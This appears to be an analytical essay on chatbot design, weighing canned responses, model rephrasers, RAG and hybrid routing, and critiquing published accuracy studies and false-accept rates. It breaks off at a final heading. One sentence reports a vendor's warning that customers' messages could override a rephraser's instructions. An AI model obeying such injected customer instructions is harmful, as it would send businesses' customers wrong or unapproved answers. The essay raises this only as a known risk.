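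Companies can turn on strict mode for particular topics, and if several modes are active, the strictest applies. A shop could let the model chat freely about which boots suit a wet climate but restrict it to approved text once the customer mentions refunds. I think dividing the work this way is more sensible than using similarity scores alone, because it puts the tightest control where mistakes do the most harm. The system still has to recognise that the topic has changed.

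### Approved text that a model rephrases

Rasa makes software for building chatbots. These bots normally send text as designers wrote it, and they can choose among several versions based on, for example, whether the customer has logged in. Companies can also add a rephraser, a language model that uses the conversation so far to rewrite the approved text so that it sounds more natural.

Rasa's *Assistant Tone* says the rephraser preserves the original meaning and facts, but the technical reference, *Contextual Response Rephraser*, warns that the model sometimes alters the meaning slightly and may lose structure such as bullet points. The customer's messages also become part of the prompt, so a malicious customer may be able to override the instructions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies, makes changes of meaning less likely but doesn't rule them out.

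An ordinary customer can also cause problems, for example by writing, "Can I return an opened item? Just yes or no, please." The approved answer has a time limit, a condition and an exception, and a rephraser that answers only yes or no has to drop all three.

By default, Rasa rephrases its built-in responses, such as the offer of further help, but rephrases a company's own responses only where the company has asked for it. Rasa lists a known fault with the built-in responses, in which the bot answers a question from the company's documents and then sends a reworded version of the same answer instead of offering further help.

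Rasa recommends the written versions for wording that has to stay fixed. It also provides tests that score whether a reworded reply agrees with a reference text, with a pass mark of 0.90 in its example. These tests run on conversations the company has prepared, so they don't stop a bad rewording from reaching a live customer.

NeMo Guardrails has a similar command. In an example from NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a designer asks the bot to say something like "How are you?" and the customer reads, "Hi there, how are you today?" Parlant's documentation describes its intermediate "composited" mode in two conflicting ways. According to one page, the model borrows only the style of the approved texts. According to *Message Generation*, the software joins approved fragments with generated ones. A shop that relied on this mode to state its returns policy would need to find out which description is true,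 because a reply that copies only the style of an approved text could state the wrong policy.

### Generated answers, with and without FAQ entries

With exact responses turned off, Amazon Lex gives the retrieved entries to a language model, which writes the reply. A good FAQ entry contains a whole answer, so a rule is less likely to be separated from its exception than when software splits a long document into chunks. But the model usually receives several entries at once and can combine facts that people approved only separately, as with the returns label in the table.

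Parlant gives an example of free generation that is close to the shop's. The model has instructions to always mention the 30-day return policy when discussing returns. A customer asks, "Can I return this shirt?" The model agrees, asks for a receipt and offers an exchange, but doesn't mention the 30 days.

Parlant makes the model fill in a form before it writes a reply, restating each important instruction and noting how the reply will follow it. On Parlant's own tests, this method succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 86.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 81.5% for writing the reply directly. That is a useful gain, but the method still fails about one time in ten. Even the sample reply that Parlant presents as a success promises "a full refund", which neither instruction in the example mentions.

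A company can also check a reply after the model has written it. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* includes a flow that runs a fact check on the bot's answer and, if the score is below 0.5, removes the answer and tells the user that the bot doesn't know. NVIDIA supplies prompts that a model can use to check inputs, outputs and facts, but its *Guardrail Catalog* calls them only a starting point and tells companies to evaluate them further before using them with customers.

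### A bot that chooses entries and lets rules advise it

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers customers of a financial platform. The system uses a language model mainly to choose an FAQ entry, ask the customer for more detail, or propose a handover to a person, and avoids having it write answers freely.

A first call to the model sorts the message into one of seven kinds of request and rewrites it as a search query. The system then runs three searches of the FAQ store. One looks for shared words, and the other two compare embeddings of the query with embeddings of the entries' titles and descriptions. To merge the three ranked lists, it gives each entry a score:

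score = sum of w / (40 + rank), over the lists in which the entry appears

The weight w is 1.05 for the word search, 0.85 for titles and 1.00 for descriptions. Suppose the imaginary shop used this system, and its entry "Returning opened items" came third in the word search, first for titles and second for descriptions. Its score would be 1.05/43 + 0.85/41 + 1.00/42, or about 0.069. An entry called "My parcel arrived opened" that came first in the word search but appeared in neither other list would score 1.05/41, or about 0.026. Because the formula adds 40 to each rank, first place adds only slightly more to the score than tenth, so an entry scores highest when it appears in several lists.

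The system keeps the 50 highest-scoring entries and passes them to a reranker, a model that reads the query and an entry together and scores how well they match. Reranking is slower than comparing embeddings, but it can detect differences that embedding the query and entry separately would miss.

While these searches run, the system looks up facts about the customer and tests them against business rules. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. In the shop, one rule might require that the item is a pair of socks and that the packet is open. The system puts any rule that applies at the top of the list of evidence, above the FAQ entries. The language model then weighs them together, so the rule doesn't send an answer itself.

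Wu and colleagues let the model ignore rules because systems that always obey them tend to apply them too often when the customer data is unreliable. However, the model can also ignore a rule that was right. Ordinary program code still controls some decisions, such as how many times the bot may ask for clarification and when it actually hands the customer to a person.

Once the model has chosen an entry, the system takes the reply from that entry. This works much like a canned response, unless the system also wraps the reply in a summary that the model writes, in which case some of what the customer reads is the model's own text.

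The researchers tested the stages separately on 309 past questions. The right entry was among the 50 candidates for 97% of them, but the reranker put it first for only 56%. A bot that sent the top-ranked approved answer would therefore have picked the wrong entry for 44%. The language model, which read the top 20 entries and chose one, was right for 81%. Replacing the Qwen model with GPT-4o improved the final figure by less than one percentage point. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better.

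Further training helped more. A reranker trained on the platform's own questions put the right entry first for 28 of 37 test questions, up from 21. Wu and colleagues also trained the final decision model on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions. In one case, the untrained model chose the entry on anti-phishing codes for a question about a login credential, while the trained model correctly chose the one on trading passwords. The original system passed 86.5% of 200 complete chats, in which every turn had to be right. The new reranker raised this to 88.5%, the new decision model to 90.5%, and the two together to 92.5%. A difference of two points is only four chats, so I wouldn't rely on the exact sizes of these gains.

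These scores measure whether the bot chose a suitable entry or action. They don't measure whether the optional summary kept the entry's meaning, and an outdated entry could still count as a correct choice. The researchers also didn't fully measure how well the business rules worked, although those may be the most important part for preventing off-policy answers.

After launch, reviewers rated 89.5% of 1,508 chats from the new system as accurate, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 chats from the older RAG-only system. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with samples this large, but the chats came from different entry points on the platform, so one group of customers may have asked easier questions. The new system also added rules and clarifying questions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from choosing stored answers.

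### Adding more ways to ask the same question

All these stores depend on recognising questions worded in ways the designers didn't foresee. For example, a customer who wants to return an opened product might ask, "I took it out of the box, is it too late to send it back?" A language model can help by writing many versions of each stored question, all linked to the same approved answer. NeMo Guardrails already uses example questions in this way, whether a person or a model writes them. Parlant searches by draft, so its equivalent is to attach sample drafts to a canned response.

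The system uses the model's sentences only for matching, so customers never read them. The company gets some of a language model's ability to vary phrasing without letting it write answers, and this takes far less staff time than writing the variants by hand.

However, a bad variant can keep producing wrong answers for as long as it is stored. Suppose the model rewrites "Can I return an opened item?" as "Can I return a used item?", but the shop doesn't accept used items. A customer who types the second question will get the answer about opened items. No similarity threshold can prevent this, because the question matches the stored variant exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1 if the system compares only the messages. Someone who knows the policy should therefore check that the approved answer is true for each variant before the system stores it.

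## How much does adding canned responses reduce wrong answers?

Pattnayak and colleagues tested their Oracle prototype on 10,000 support questions. Canned responses alone were right for 53%, RAG alone for 91%, and the hybrid for 95%. The hybrid made a little over half as many errors as RAG. Most of that improvement probably came from something other than the canned responses, so a company that adds them to an existing RAG chatbot may not see a similar gain.

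The researchers sorted the questions by the route they should take in the hybrid: FAQ (canned response), contextual (blend) or out-of-domain (RAG alone).

| Kind of question | Share of test | Canned only | RAG only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | 40% | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Contextual | 30% | 49% | 92% | 96% |
| Out-of-domain | 30% | 5% | 90% | 93% |
| All | 100% | 53% | 91% | 95% |

### Where the gain over RAG came from

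The hybrid beat RAG by 5 points on FAQ questions, 4 on contextual ones and 3 on out-of-domain ones. Weighted by their shares of the test, these gains are

0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 4.1 points

About half of the hybrid's lead over the plain RAG system comes from the questions that get a canned response. The 0.9 points from out-of-domain questions can't come from canned text, because the hybrid doesn't use any for those questions. Pattnayak and colleagues credit those points to better handling of context, which suggests that the plain RAG system lacked the component that tracks the conversation. If adding that component raised the RAG system's accuracy by 3 points on every kind of question, RAG alone would reach 94%, and the hybrid's lead would shrink to about one point.

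The FAQ result is also odd, because the canned-only system got 93% of these questions right and the hybrid got 96%, although both answer them with canned responses. The hybrid can't have generated correct answers to many of the questions the canned-only system got wrong, because it averaged 65 milliseconds on FAQ questions, the same as the canned-only system. If it had passed even 3% of them to RAG, which took 376 milliseconds, the average would have risen to about 74. The hybrid may have recognised the questions better, perhaps by using the chat history.

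A company could instead simply join the two older systems, sending FAQ questions to the canned one and everything else to RAG. On Oracle's figures, the result would be

0.4 × 93 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.3 × 90 = 91.8%

This is only 0.8 points better than RAG alone. The other 3.3 points came from other changes the researchers made. An ablation, which removes one component at a time and repeats the test, would have shown which ones, but they left this to future work.

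### What counted as a correct answer

With 10,000 questions, a four-point gap probably isn't due to chance. The bigger problem is how the researchers judged which answers were right.

For an FAQ question, the system was scored as correct if it fetched the right entry. That shows whether it recognised the question, but an entry with last year's price would still count as correct. For the other questions, the answer had to have a cosine similarity of 90% to a reference answer. RAG writes its own text instead of returning an entry, so it presumably had to pass the similarity test on FAQ questions too. If so, the two systems were scored differently on the same questions, which could easily account for the difference between 93% and 91%.

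Cosine similarity is a bad test of whether an answer is true. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but when one of the two sentences was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found the same weakness with a different embedding model, where a reference answer remained very similar to its own negation. In the imaginary shop, a reply that promises a refund on sale boots could therefore pass a 90% test against a reference answer that refuses one. A correct reply such as "No, exchange only" could fail, because it may be too short to be similar enough to a full paragraph.

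Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether embeddings can detect hallucinations in RAG answers. Embeddings worked well on artificial examples, but in tests with real hallucinations from several language models, they wrongly flagged 88% of the sound answers in one collection and 50% in another. Sinha explains that a plausible hallucination stays close in meaning to the source document while getting a fact wrong. Oracle's researchers had a somewhat easier task because they compared answers with reference answers instead of source documents. Even so, a wrong number or a missing "not" would be just as hard to detect.

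The researchers also didn't count hallucinations separately. They say the hybrid makes hallucinations less likely on common questions, which is reasonable, but their accuracy figures group invented answers with irrelevant and incomplete ones, so the 4.1 points could include a large fall in invented answers or almost none.

The choice of questions may also have helped the hybrid. The hardest case for a router is a question that looks like an FAQ but needs a different answer, such as one about cancelling a refund request. Pattnayak and colleagues define FAQ questions as "high-confidence queries resolved via canned responses". If they sorted the questions by the router's own scores, the categories can't show whether high scores were justified. If people sorted them, they may have picked clear examples of each kind. The 40/30/30 split also looks like a design choice, and a company's real traffic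 could be quite different.

The response times also raise doubts about the result. The hybrid averaged only 182 milliseconds on contextual questions, which would require at least 63% of them to skip generation and take the 65 milliseconds of a canned response. In that case, most of the "blended" answers in the test weren't blended, and the 96% accuracy is weak evidence about blending. Weighting the three categories' average times by their shares gives an overall average of 194 milliseconds, but the researchers report 180. The same calculation gives almost exactly the reported averages for the two older systems.

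### What people found when they read the conversations

Three people who knew Oracle's cloud support also read 500 of the hybrid's dialogues and found errors in 32, or 6.4%. They sorted the errors into four types:

| Type of error | Dialogues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | 7 | A question about integrating an API for several platforms got a general FAQ answer about using APIs |
| Long conversation | 11 | The system stayed on billing after the customer had moved on |
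| Retrieval | 8 | A question about the latest number of cloud regions led to outdated documents |
| Feedback | 6 | A customer gave a correct answer a bad rating because it was slow |

The reviewers' findings are better evidence than the similarity scores, but they don't show how much the canned responses reduced errors, because the reviewers read only the hybrid's dialogues and none from RAG alone. The reviewers also had no category for invented content, so if the system retrieved the right page and then added a false detail, they had no obvious place to record it.

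Some of the 32 dialogues may not contain a wrong answer. The paper's example of a feedback error was a correct answer, and the long-conversation category includes slow replies. Without the six feedback errors, the rate would be 5.2%. Another part of the paper gives different shares for three of the four types, including 10% for feedback instead of 19%, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

The seven wrong intents are the most relevant to canned responses. In the API example, the hybrid sent approved text to a customer who had asked something else. Pattnayak and colleagues attribute the error to the question being worded much like the FAQ. Plain RAG might have answered correctly, since it would have searched the documents instead of stopping at the nearest FAQ.

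Accuracy also fell as the number of questions rose, from 96% with 1,000 or 5,000 questions to 95% with 10,000, 94% with 20,000 and 92% with 50,000. The error rate doubled, although the mix of categories stayed the same. The researchers call this graceful degradation and mention retrieval bottlenecks, but those should mainly slow answers, and the average time only rose from 174 to 193 milliseconds. Perhaps the larger sets contained less familiar questions. If customer ratings were adjusting the thresholds during the test, 50,000 interactions would also have allowed 500 adjustments, and lower thresholds would have let in worse matches. The researchers report RAG's accuracy only for 10,000 questions, where it was 91%, so it isn't clear that the hybrid keeps its lead with 50,000.

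### Why fixing the common questions may not help much

The effect of a canned route depends on how many questions it handles and how often the generator would have got those questions wrong. For any system with several routes,

total error rate = sum over routes of (share of traffic × error rate on that route)

For Oracle's plain RAG system, grouping the questions by the route they would take in the hybrid gives

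0.4 × 9% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.6% + 2.4% + 3.0% = 9.0%

FAQ questions account for 3.6 points of the 9% error rate, so even perfect canned responses, always sent to the right customer, would leave it at 5.4%. Oracle's canned-only system got 7% of the FAQ questions wrong, so using it for those questions would lower the overall error rate by only 0.4 × (9 − 7) = 0.8 points.

Canned responses reduce errors even less if RAG already does well on the questions people ask most. Suppose half of the messages to the imaginary shop are about opening hours and parcel tracking, and RAG gets 2% of these wrong. The other half are about things like faulty boots bought in a sale with a gift card, and RAG gets 16% of those wrong. The total error rate is 9%. Flawless canned responses for the easy half would bring it down to 8%. Using no canned responses but reducing the error rate on the hard half from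 16% to 12% would bring it down to 7%.

*IRB* (2026), which describes a method for building tests of factual accuracy, found that every language model it tested did well when the search had found all the documents needed to answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the search failed, although the strongest models often declined to answer instead of inventing something. If the search usually works for a company's most common questions, canned responses may mostly replace answers that current models already get right.

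Canned responses can also increase the total number of errors. If they are wrong more often than the generator would have been on the same questions, sending more traffic to them adds more errors.

The strongest reason to use canned responses may be that some errors cost much more than others. Suppose refund questions are 2% of the shop's messages, RAG gets 10% of them wrong, and each error costs $50. RAG gets 9% of the other messages wrong, at $1 per error. Refund errors then cost an average of 0.02 × 0.10 × $50 = $0.10 per message, and other errors cost about $0.09. Perfect canned responses for refunds would lower the error rate of about 9% by only 0.2 percentage points, but would cut the expected cost of errors by more than half. A company that chooses which canned responses to write by how often customers ask each question would probably miss this saving.

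### Other tests of stored answers

*HybridRAG* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compares the same language models with and without a store of answers. A model wrote roughly 130,000 question-and-answer pairs from a collection of PDF files. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the system sends the stored answer, and otherwise it uses RAG. Nobody approved the answers, so they aren't canned responses, but the router works much as it would with canned responses.

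The researchers scored the systems with F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, reported on a scale of 0 to 100. They tested two small models. The hybrid scored 24.4 with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 23.3 for plain RAG, and 19.4 with Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 15.3. However, the hybrid could also use descriptions of tables and figures, which plain RAG ignored. A simplified hybrid without those descriptions scored 23.6 with Llama and 18.8 with Qwen.

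With Llama, the stored answers themselves added about a third of a point. The simplified hybrid did worse than plain RAG on five of the seven kinds of document, including legal texts and manuals, and the average rose only because of newspapers and textbooks. These results are hard to apply to a customer-service bot because the gain depends so much on the model and the documents. Word overlap is also a crude measure, and both models are small and old.

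Kim and colleagues also tried different thresholds. The stored answers covered 13% of the questions at 0.9 and 80% at 0.7, but answer quality fell at the lower threshold. The questions added by a lower threshold match the store less well, so an error rate measured at a low hit rate (the share of questions answered from the store) will be too low for a higher one.

In *URAG*, Nguyen and Quan (2025) tested a similar design at a Vietnamese university. Their admissions chatbot looks for a matching FAQ entry first and uses RAG if there isn't one. Language models wrote many of the entries. Human experts judged 314 of the chatbot's 500 answers correct (62.8%), compared with 54.4% for GPT-4o, 50.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

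The three commercial chatbots could search the web but didn't have the 300 university documents that the researchers had prepared, so the result mainly shows that good documents help. To measure the effect of the FAQ step, Nguyen and Quan would have needed to test the same system without it. Answers from the FAQ were slightly more accurate than those from RAG, but the FAQ also handled the more familiar questions. The university then ran the chatbot for four months, and the researchers report its usage and response times, but not its accuracy.

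### Improving the generator instead

LinkedIn reduced hallucinations without using canned responses. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, compared plain RAG with a support agent told to answer from the retrieved articles and not rely on what the model learned in training. Another model checked each reply for claims the articles didn't support. It flagged hallucinations in 5.3% of the plain RAG replies and fewer than 0.1% of the agent's. The agent's answers were also more complete.

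Canned responses could hardly match that. Even if they covered 40% of traffic, never contained a false claim and always went to the right customers, they would reduce the hallucination rate from 5.3% to 3.2%, assuming RAG hallucinated equally often on all questions.

The LinkedIn result comes from only 100 support interactions, which the researchers ran several times each. Repeated runs show how consistent the system is on those questions, but not how it would handle different ones. Zero hallucinations on 100 unrelated questions would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In the Indian consumer-complaints bot, by contrast, telling a small model to stay within the retrieved text made little difference. Better instructions can evidently help a lot, but a company would have to test its own instructions.

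Training can also reduce unsupported claims. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a support agent at the technology company T-Tech. They trained the first to imitate a stronger model's answers and rewarded the second for making claims supported by the evidence it retrieved. In a live trial, expert reviewers found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the first version's answers and 0.6% of the second's.

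The evidence is better for restricting a model to an approved list when it has to choose something specific. Airbnb's support assistant can show customers an action, such as a button that starts a cancellation. The older version sometimes referred to actions that didn't exist. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that must pick an action by its ID, and the software rejects any ID not on the list. On about 1,000 replayed requests, invented actions fell from 2.14% to zero.

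Canned responses work in a similar way, since the model can choose a wrong entry but can't make one up. Airbnb's list removed invented actions, but the rest of each reply didn't become more reliable. The share of replies with correct content was 91.7% with the new system and 92.6% with the old one, and errors in attributing facts about the customer's account rose from 0.1% to 6.2%. Some of those errors were only citation mismatches, but in others the model filled in missing information.

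### Scripted bots against generative ones in live use

T-Tech later compared the better of its two agents with an older scripted bot that recognised 29 intents. The company randomly assigned customers to one or the other for eight days. Reviewers who didn't know which system they were reading found at least one error in 25.9% of the scripted bot's interactions and 9.3% of the generative agent's.

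| Error | Scripted bot | Generative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action unrelated to the customer's needs | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Question unrelated to the customer's needs | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's needs | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Failure to respond to the customer's frustration | 2.1% | 0.7% |

In T-Tech's trial, the scripted bot was less accurate overall than the generative agent, mostly because it did things the customer didn't need. Prewritten behaviour therefore isn't necessarily safe. Bad advice, the error closest to what canned responses are meant to prevent, was slightly more common with the generative agent, though the difference could be chance. A hybrid might do better than either system if it used scripts only where they clearly fit, but T-Tech didn't test one.

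In an earlier T-Tech trial, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*) compared a workflow that used a scripted chatbot with a model that had learned from staff and handed uncertain steps back to them. Staff time per customer fell by 16%, but blind reviewers found no change in how correctly the company resolved problems. Staff in both groups may have caught many of the errors.

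Other field trials didn't measure wrong answers. In *MindFlow* (2025), an online shop tested a generative agent against a rule-based bot and counted the share of replies that came from the AI instead of staff. LinkedIn's two-week trial measured how many customers solved their problem without staff and whether the system sent requests to the right place. A chatbot can improve on all these measures while giving more false answers, as long as customers believe them.

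None of these trials compares a generative chatbot with the same chatbot plus canned responses.

### How to measure the effect properly

A good trial would keep the language model, the documents and the handling of chat history the same in both groups, and switch only the canned route on or off. The RAG-only group should also have the approved answers in its document store, because writing canned responses forces a company to settle and record its policies, and RAG can use that information too. The trial would then test whether sending the approved words unchanged is better than letting the model read them and write its own reply. A third group could receive blended answers, to show whether blending adds anything.

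The company could first test the new system without showing its replies to customers. Zhao and colleagues did this by running real requests through both of Airbnb's systems and showing customers only the old system's replies. If 40% of the questions get canned responses, reviewers only have to compare the two systems' answers to those questions, because the systems are otherwise the same.

This can save reviewers a lot of work. If the company instead reviewed separate random samples from each group, it would need about 630 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 9% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 9% to 8.2%, which is what simply joining Oracle's two older systems would give, would take about 19,000 per group.

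Replaying old requests can't show what happens after the first reply, because a different reply would have led to a different conversation. The company needs a live trial to find that out. It should assign each customer to a group at random and keep them there, as T-Tech and LinkedIn did, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get both systems.

T-Tech's review is a good model for judging the answers. T-Tech selected conversations at random, mixed the groups together, and recorded a type of error only if at least three of five reviewers chose it. Reviewers in a trial of canned responses should check each answer against the company's current policy instead of the stored text, or an outdated canned response would count as correct. They should also count invented claims, off-policy promises, irrelevant answers and refusals separately for each route, because a single accuracy figure would not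 show whether the canned route had only replaced invented answers with irrelevant ones.

The trial should also last longer than eight days or two weeks. Staff will probably have checked the canned responses just before launch, so a short trial would test them when they are most accurate. The company would learn more by continuing until some of its prices or policies had changed.

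## How often does the system send the wrong approved answer?

A canned response can be true, up to date and approved by a lawyer, and still be wrong for the customer who receives it. Sending a stored answer that doesn't fit the question is called a false accept, and failing to use one that does fit is called a false reject. Published false-accept rates range from about 1% to more than 60%. Some systems are better than others, but much of the spread comes from researchers dividing the errors by different totals and testing very different mixes of questions.

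### Similar questions with different answers

Two questions can get a high similarity score even when they need different answers, according to *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026). "Can my dog eat honey" and the vaguer "what's the deal with dogs and honey" can score high, and one answer can serve both. "How do I pause my subscription" can also score high against a question about how to cancel it, but the two need different answers. A customer who wanted to pause and receives the cancellation steps may follow them and lose the subscription.

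The questions about pausing and cancelling are both about managing a subscription, and if the customers phrase them alike, only one word differs, so their embeddings are close together. The word that decides the answer has only a small effect. Other small changes can cause the same problem:

| What changes | Stored question | Customer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Can I return a coat I bought last week? | Can I return a coat I bought last year? |
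| Negation | Which boots are waterproof? | Which boots aren't waterproof? |
| Product | Can I return opened boots? | Can I return opened socks? |
| Direction | How do I convert audio to video? | How do I convert video to audio? |

The last pair, adapted from Xin and Abouelseoud, contains the same words in a different order. Rasool, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Test Input Generation for Semantic Caches*, found similar errors with questions that students might ask about their coursework. For example, a question about the word limit for one section of a report got the answer for another section.

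*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes similarity, which is how closely the customer's question matches a stored question, from validity, which is whether the stored answer gives the customer everything they asked for, including any conditions. Adding a condition such as "without a receipt" can change the right answer while barely changing the question's embedding. A similarity threshold can separate valid matches from invalid ones only if the valid ones score higher.

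Similarity scores often don't separate the questions an approved answer fits from those it doesn't. Suppose the stored question is about pausing a subscription. "I'd like a break from my monthly box" means the same thing but scores 0.82, lower than the 0.94 for "How do I cancel my subscription?" A threshold of 0.9 rejects the pause request and sends the pausing answer to the customer who wants to cancel. A threshold of 0.8 accepts both questions and 0.95 rejects both, so no threshold handles both correctly.

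A company can reduce this risk by writing canned responses for both pausing and cancelling. A question about cancelling should then match its own entry best. The risk is greatest when the store contains only one of two similar questions, because the other has no better match.

### Three ways to count the same errors

Suppose 1,000 customers write to the imaginary shop. For each message, the software finds the closest canned response and decides whether to send it. Staff later check whether the response fitted the question.

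| | Response fits | Response doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System sends it | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| System doesn't send it | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The system made 20 false accepts. Researchers could report them in three ways:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20/1,000 | 2.0% |
| questions answered from the store | 20/400 | 5.0% |
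| questions that the store should have refused | 20/580 | 3.4% |

The share of all questions that get a wrong canned response shows how often customers receive one. A system can lower this figure just by sending fewer canned responses, and one that never sends any scores 0%. Among questions answered from the store, the share that get a wrong response shows how far to trust a canned response.

The error rate among questions the store should have refused measures how well the system rejects bad matches, but it depends on which bad matches the test includes. Suppose 50 of the shop's 580 bad matches are near misses, which resemble a stored question but need a different answer. The other 530 are about unrelated things like job applications, and the system rejects them all. All 20 errors then come from the near misses, so a test that used only near misses would give the same system an error rate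 of 40% instead of 3.4%.

The names researchers give their error measures don't make clear what each rate is a share of. Xin and Abouelseoud's "error rate" is a share of all questions. Their "false-approve rate" is the share of wrong answers among those a checking model approved. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "hallucination rate", the share of bad matches the system accepted.

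### A test made of near misses

RAL2M is designed for fields such as healthcare and finance, where regulations require people to validate the answers that customers receive. The software retrieves the closest approved question-and-answer pair, and language models judge whether it fits. If they accept it, the customer gets the approved answer. Otherwise, the customer gets a fallback such as "I don't know". Customers never see text that a language model has written. Hong and colleagues use the term "judgment hallucination" for accepting a pair that doesn't fit, although the answer itself contains nothing invented.

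To test the design, the researchers took 10,020 question-and-answer pairs from five public collections and generated 82,606 questions that users might ask. Half reword a stored question. The other half are near misses that should trigger the fallback. For example, one stored answer gives the average salary of a dancer, and the near miss asks about a *professional* dancer. Two language models and five people checked the questions. The researchers used 70% of the questions for training and 30% for testing.

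| Method | Bad matches accepted | Wrong share of answers sent | Good matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.85 | 38.3% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 61.3% | 51% | 78% |
| Majority vote of five models | 49.2% | 47% | 73% |
| Debate between models | 1.1% | 16% | 7% |
| Proposed ensemble | 13.9% | 27% | 50–56% |

(The last column follows from the other published scores, which give slightly different values for the ensemble.)

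The similarity threshold accepted 42% of good matches and 38% of bad ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5 was better at telling them apart but answered "Yes" too often. It accepted more bad matches than the threshold did, but also far more good ones. The prompt allowed it to answer only "Yes" or "No", and newer models may do better.

In the debate, one model wrote a sentence in favour of sending the answer and a sentence against, and another model made the decision. This almost eliminated false accepts, but only by refusing nearly everything. Its F1 score was 0.135. F1 here combines precision (the share of sent answers that were right) and recall (the share of good matches accepted):

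F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.838 and a recall of about 0.073 give an F1 score of roughly 0.13. Customers would get the fallback for about 93% of the questions that the retrieved answer would have resolved. The loss would be smaller in a hybrid like Oracle's, because RAG would answer the rejected questions, but the company would hardly ever use its canned responses.

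Accuracy makes the weaker methods look better than they are. Most of the published scores are consistent with each other only if the retrieved answer fitted about 43% of the test questions, not half, probably because the search fetched the wrong pair for some questions that did have an answer. At 43%, a system that refused every question would have been right about 57% of the time. The similarity threshold was right 53% of the time, GPT-5 56% and the ensemble 71%.

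Some of the near misses are also debatable. One stored question is about which type of coronavirus scientists found in two species of bat, and its near miss is about which viruses they found. The researchers count the stored answer as wrong because the new question is more general, but many people would be content with it. Hong and colleagues have good reason to be strict in a system for regulated industries. Still, not every false accept in this test would mislead a customer.

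### How the ensemble decides which judges to trust

In the ensemble, five small open models vote on whether the retrieved answer fits. Counting their votes equally works badly because some models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, the votes of Qwen and Gemma had a correlation of 0.51, so if one has voted yes, a yes from the other adds less evidence than a yes from an independent model.

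Hong and colleagues point out that at least one judge was right in 98.5% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the hard part is working out which.

A further model, trained on the labelled questions, uses the embedding of the customer's question to estimate how competent each judge is on that kind of question and how uncertain each estimate is. It then adjusts the estimates using the judges' votes and gives each judge a weight between 0 and 1. A small neural network combines the results into a probability that the stored answer fits. The system sends the answer if this probability is above 0.5.

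In the researchers' worked example, two judges say yes and the third says no. For this question, the model estimates their competence at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying each estimate by its weight gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.81, so the third judge dominates. The network puts the probability of a match at 15%, and the system refuses to send the answer even though most judges approved it. (The example skips the step in which the votes adjust the competence estimates.)

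The method needs a lot of labelled questions. When trained on 5,756 questions, 10% of the training data, the ensemble accepted 47.8% of bad matches, and with half the data it still accepted 27.2%. Removing one of the five judges raised the error rate from 13.9% to 26.4%. The system also has to run all five judges for every question.

The training may also have given the ensemble an unfair advantage. The researchers generated the training and test questions in the same way, so the model could learn patterns specific to that process. One near miss, for example, asks for the name of "this English chef's sister" without saying which chef. The model could use such vagueness to identify a near miss regardless of the answer retrieved. A simpler neural network with the same training data still accepted 32.5% of bad matches, so training alone doesn't explain the result. But a company's real near misses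 may not contain the same clues.

Hong and colleagues also tested a more realistic set of 2,000 questions in Chinese about insurance and other financial services. Experts had labelled whether the retrieved answer fitted each question. The similarity threshold was accurate for 83% of the questions and the ensemble for 95%. The F1 and recall scores imply that about 16% of the answers sent by the threshold were wrong, compared with roughly 4% for the ensemble. The researchers say some of the bad matches in this set were only loosely related to the stored question, which made them easier to reject.

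### What a near-miss test says about real traffic

The 38.3% figure does not mean that a company using this threshold would send wrong answers to 38.3% of its customers. More than half of the questions in the test were bad matches, and the researchers had made most of those difficult on purpose. The effect on all customers depends on how common near misses are:

wrong share of all questions = share that are near misses × share of near misses accepted

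If 5% of real questions were near misses, the threshold would send a wrong answer to about 1.9% of all customers (0.05 × 38.3%). GPT-5 would send one to 3.1%, and the ensemble to 0.7%. These figures exclude any errors on other questions.

Even 1.9% could be a serious problem. If the shop answers 40% of its questions with canned responses, nearly 5% of those responses go to the wrong customers. At 10,000 messages a month, about 190 people would get an approved answer to a question they didn't ask.

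The rate also depends heavily on the assumption that near misses make up 5% of traffic. It would be 0.4% if they made up 1%, and 7.7% if they made up 20%. A company that sells subscriptions probably gets many questions about both pausing and cancelling, so its near misses could be common. Human reviewers of Oracle's prototype found wrong intents in 7 of 500 dialogues, or 1.4%, but this isn't directly comparable because a dialogue can contain several questions.

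### Questions outside the list

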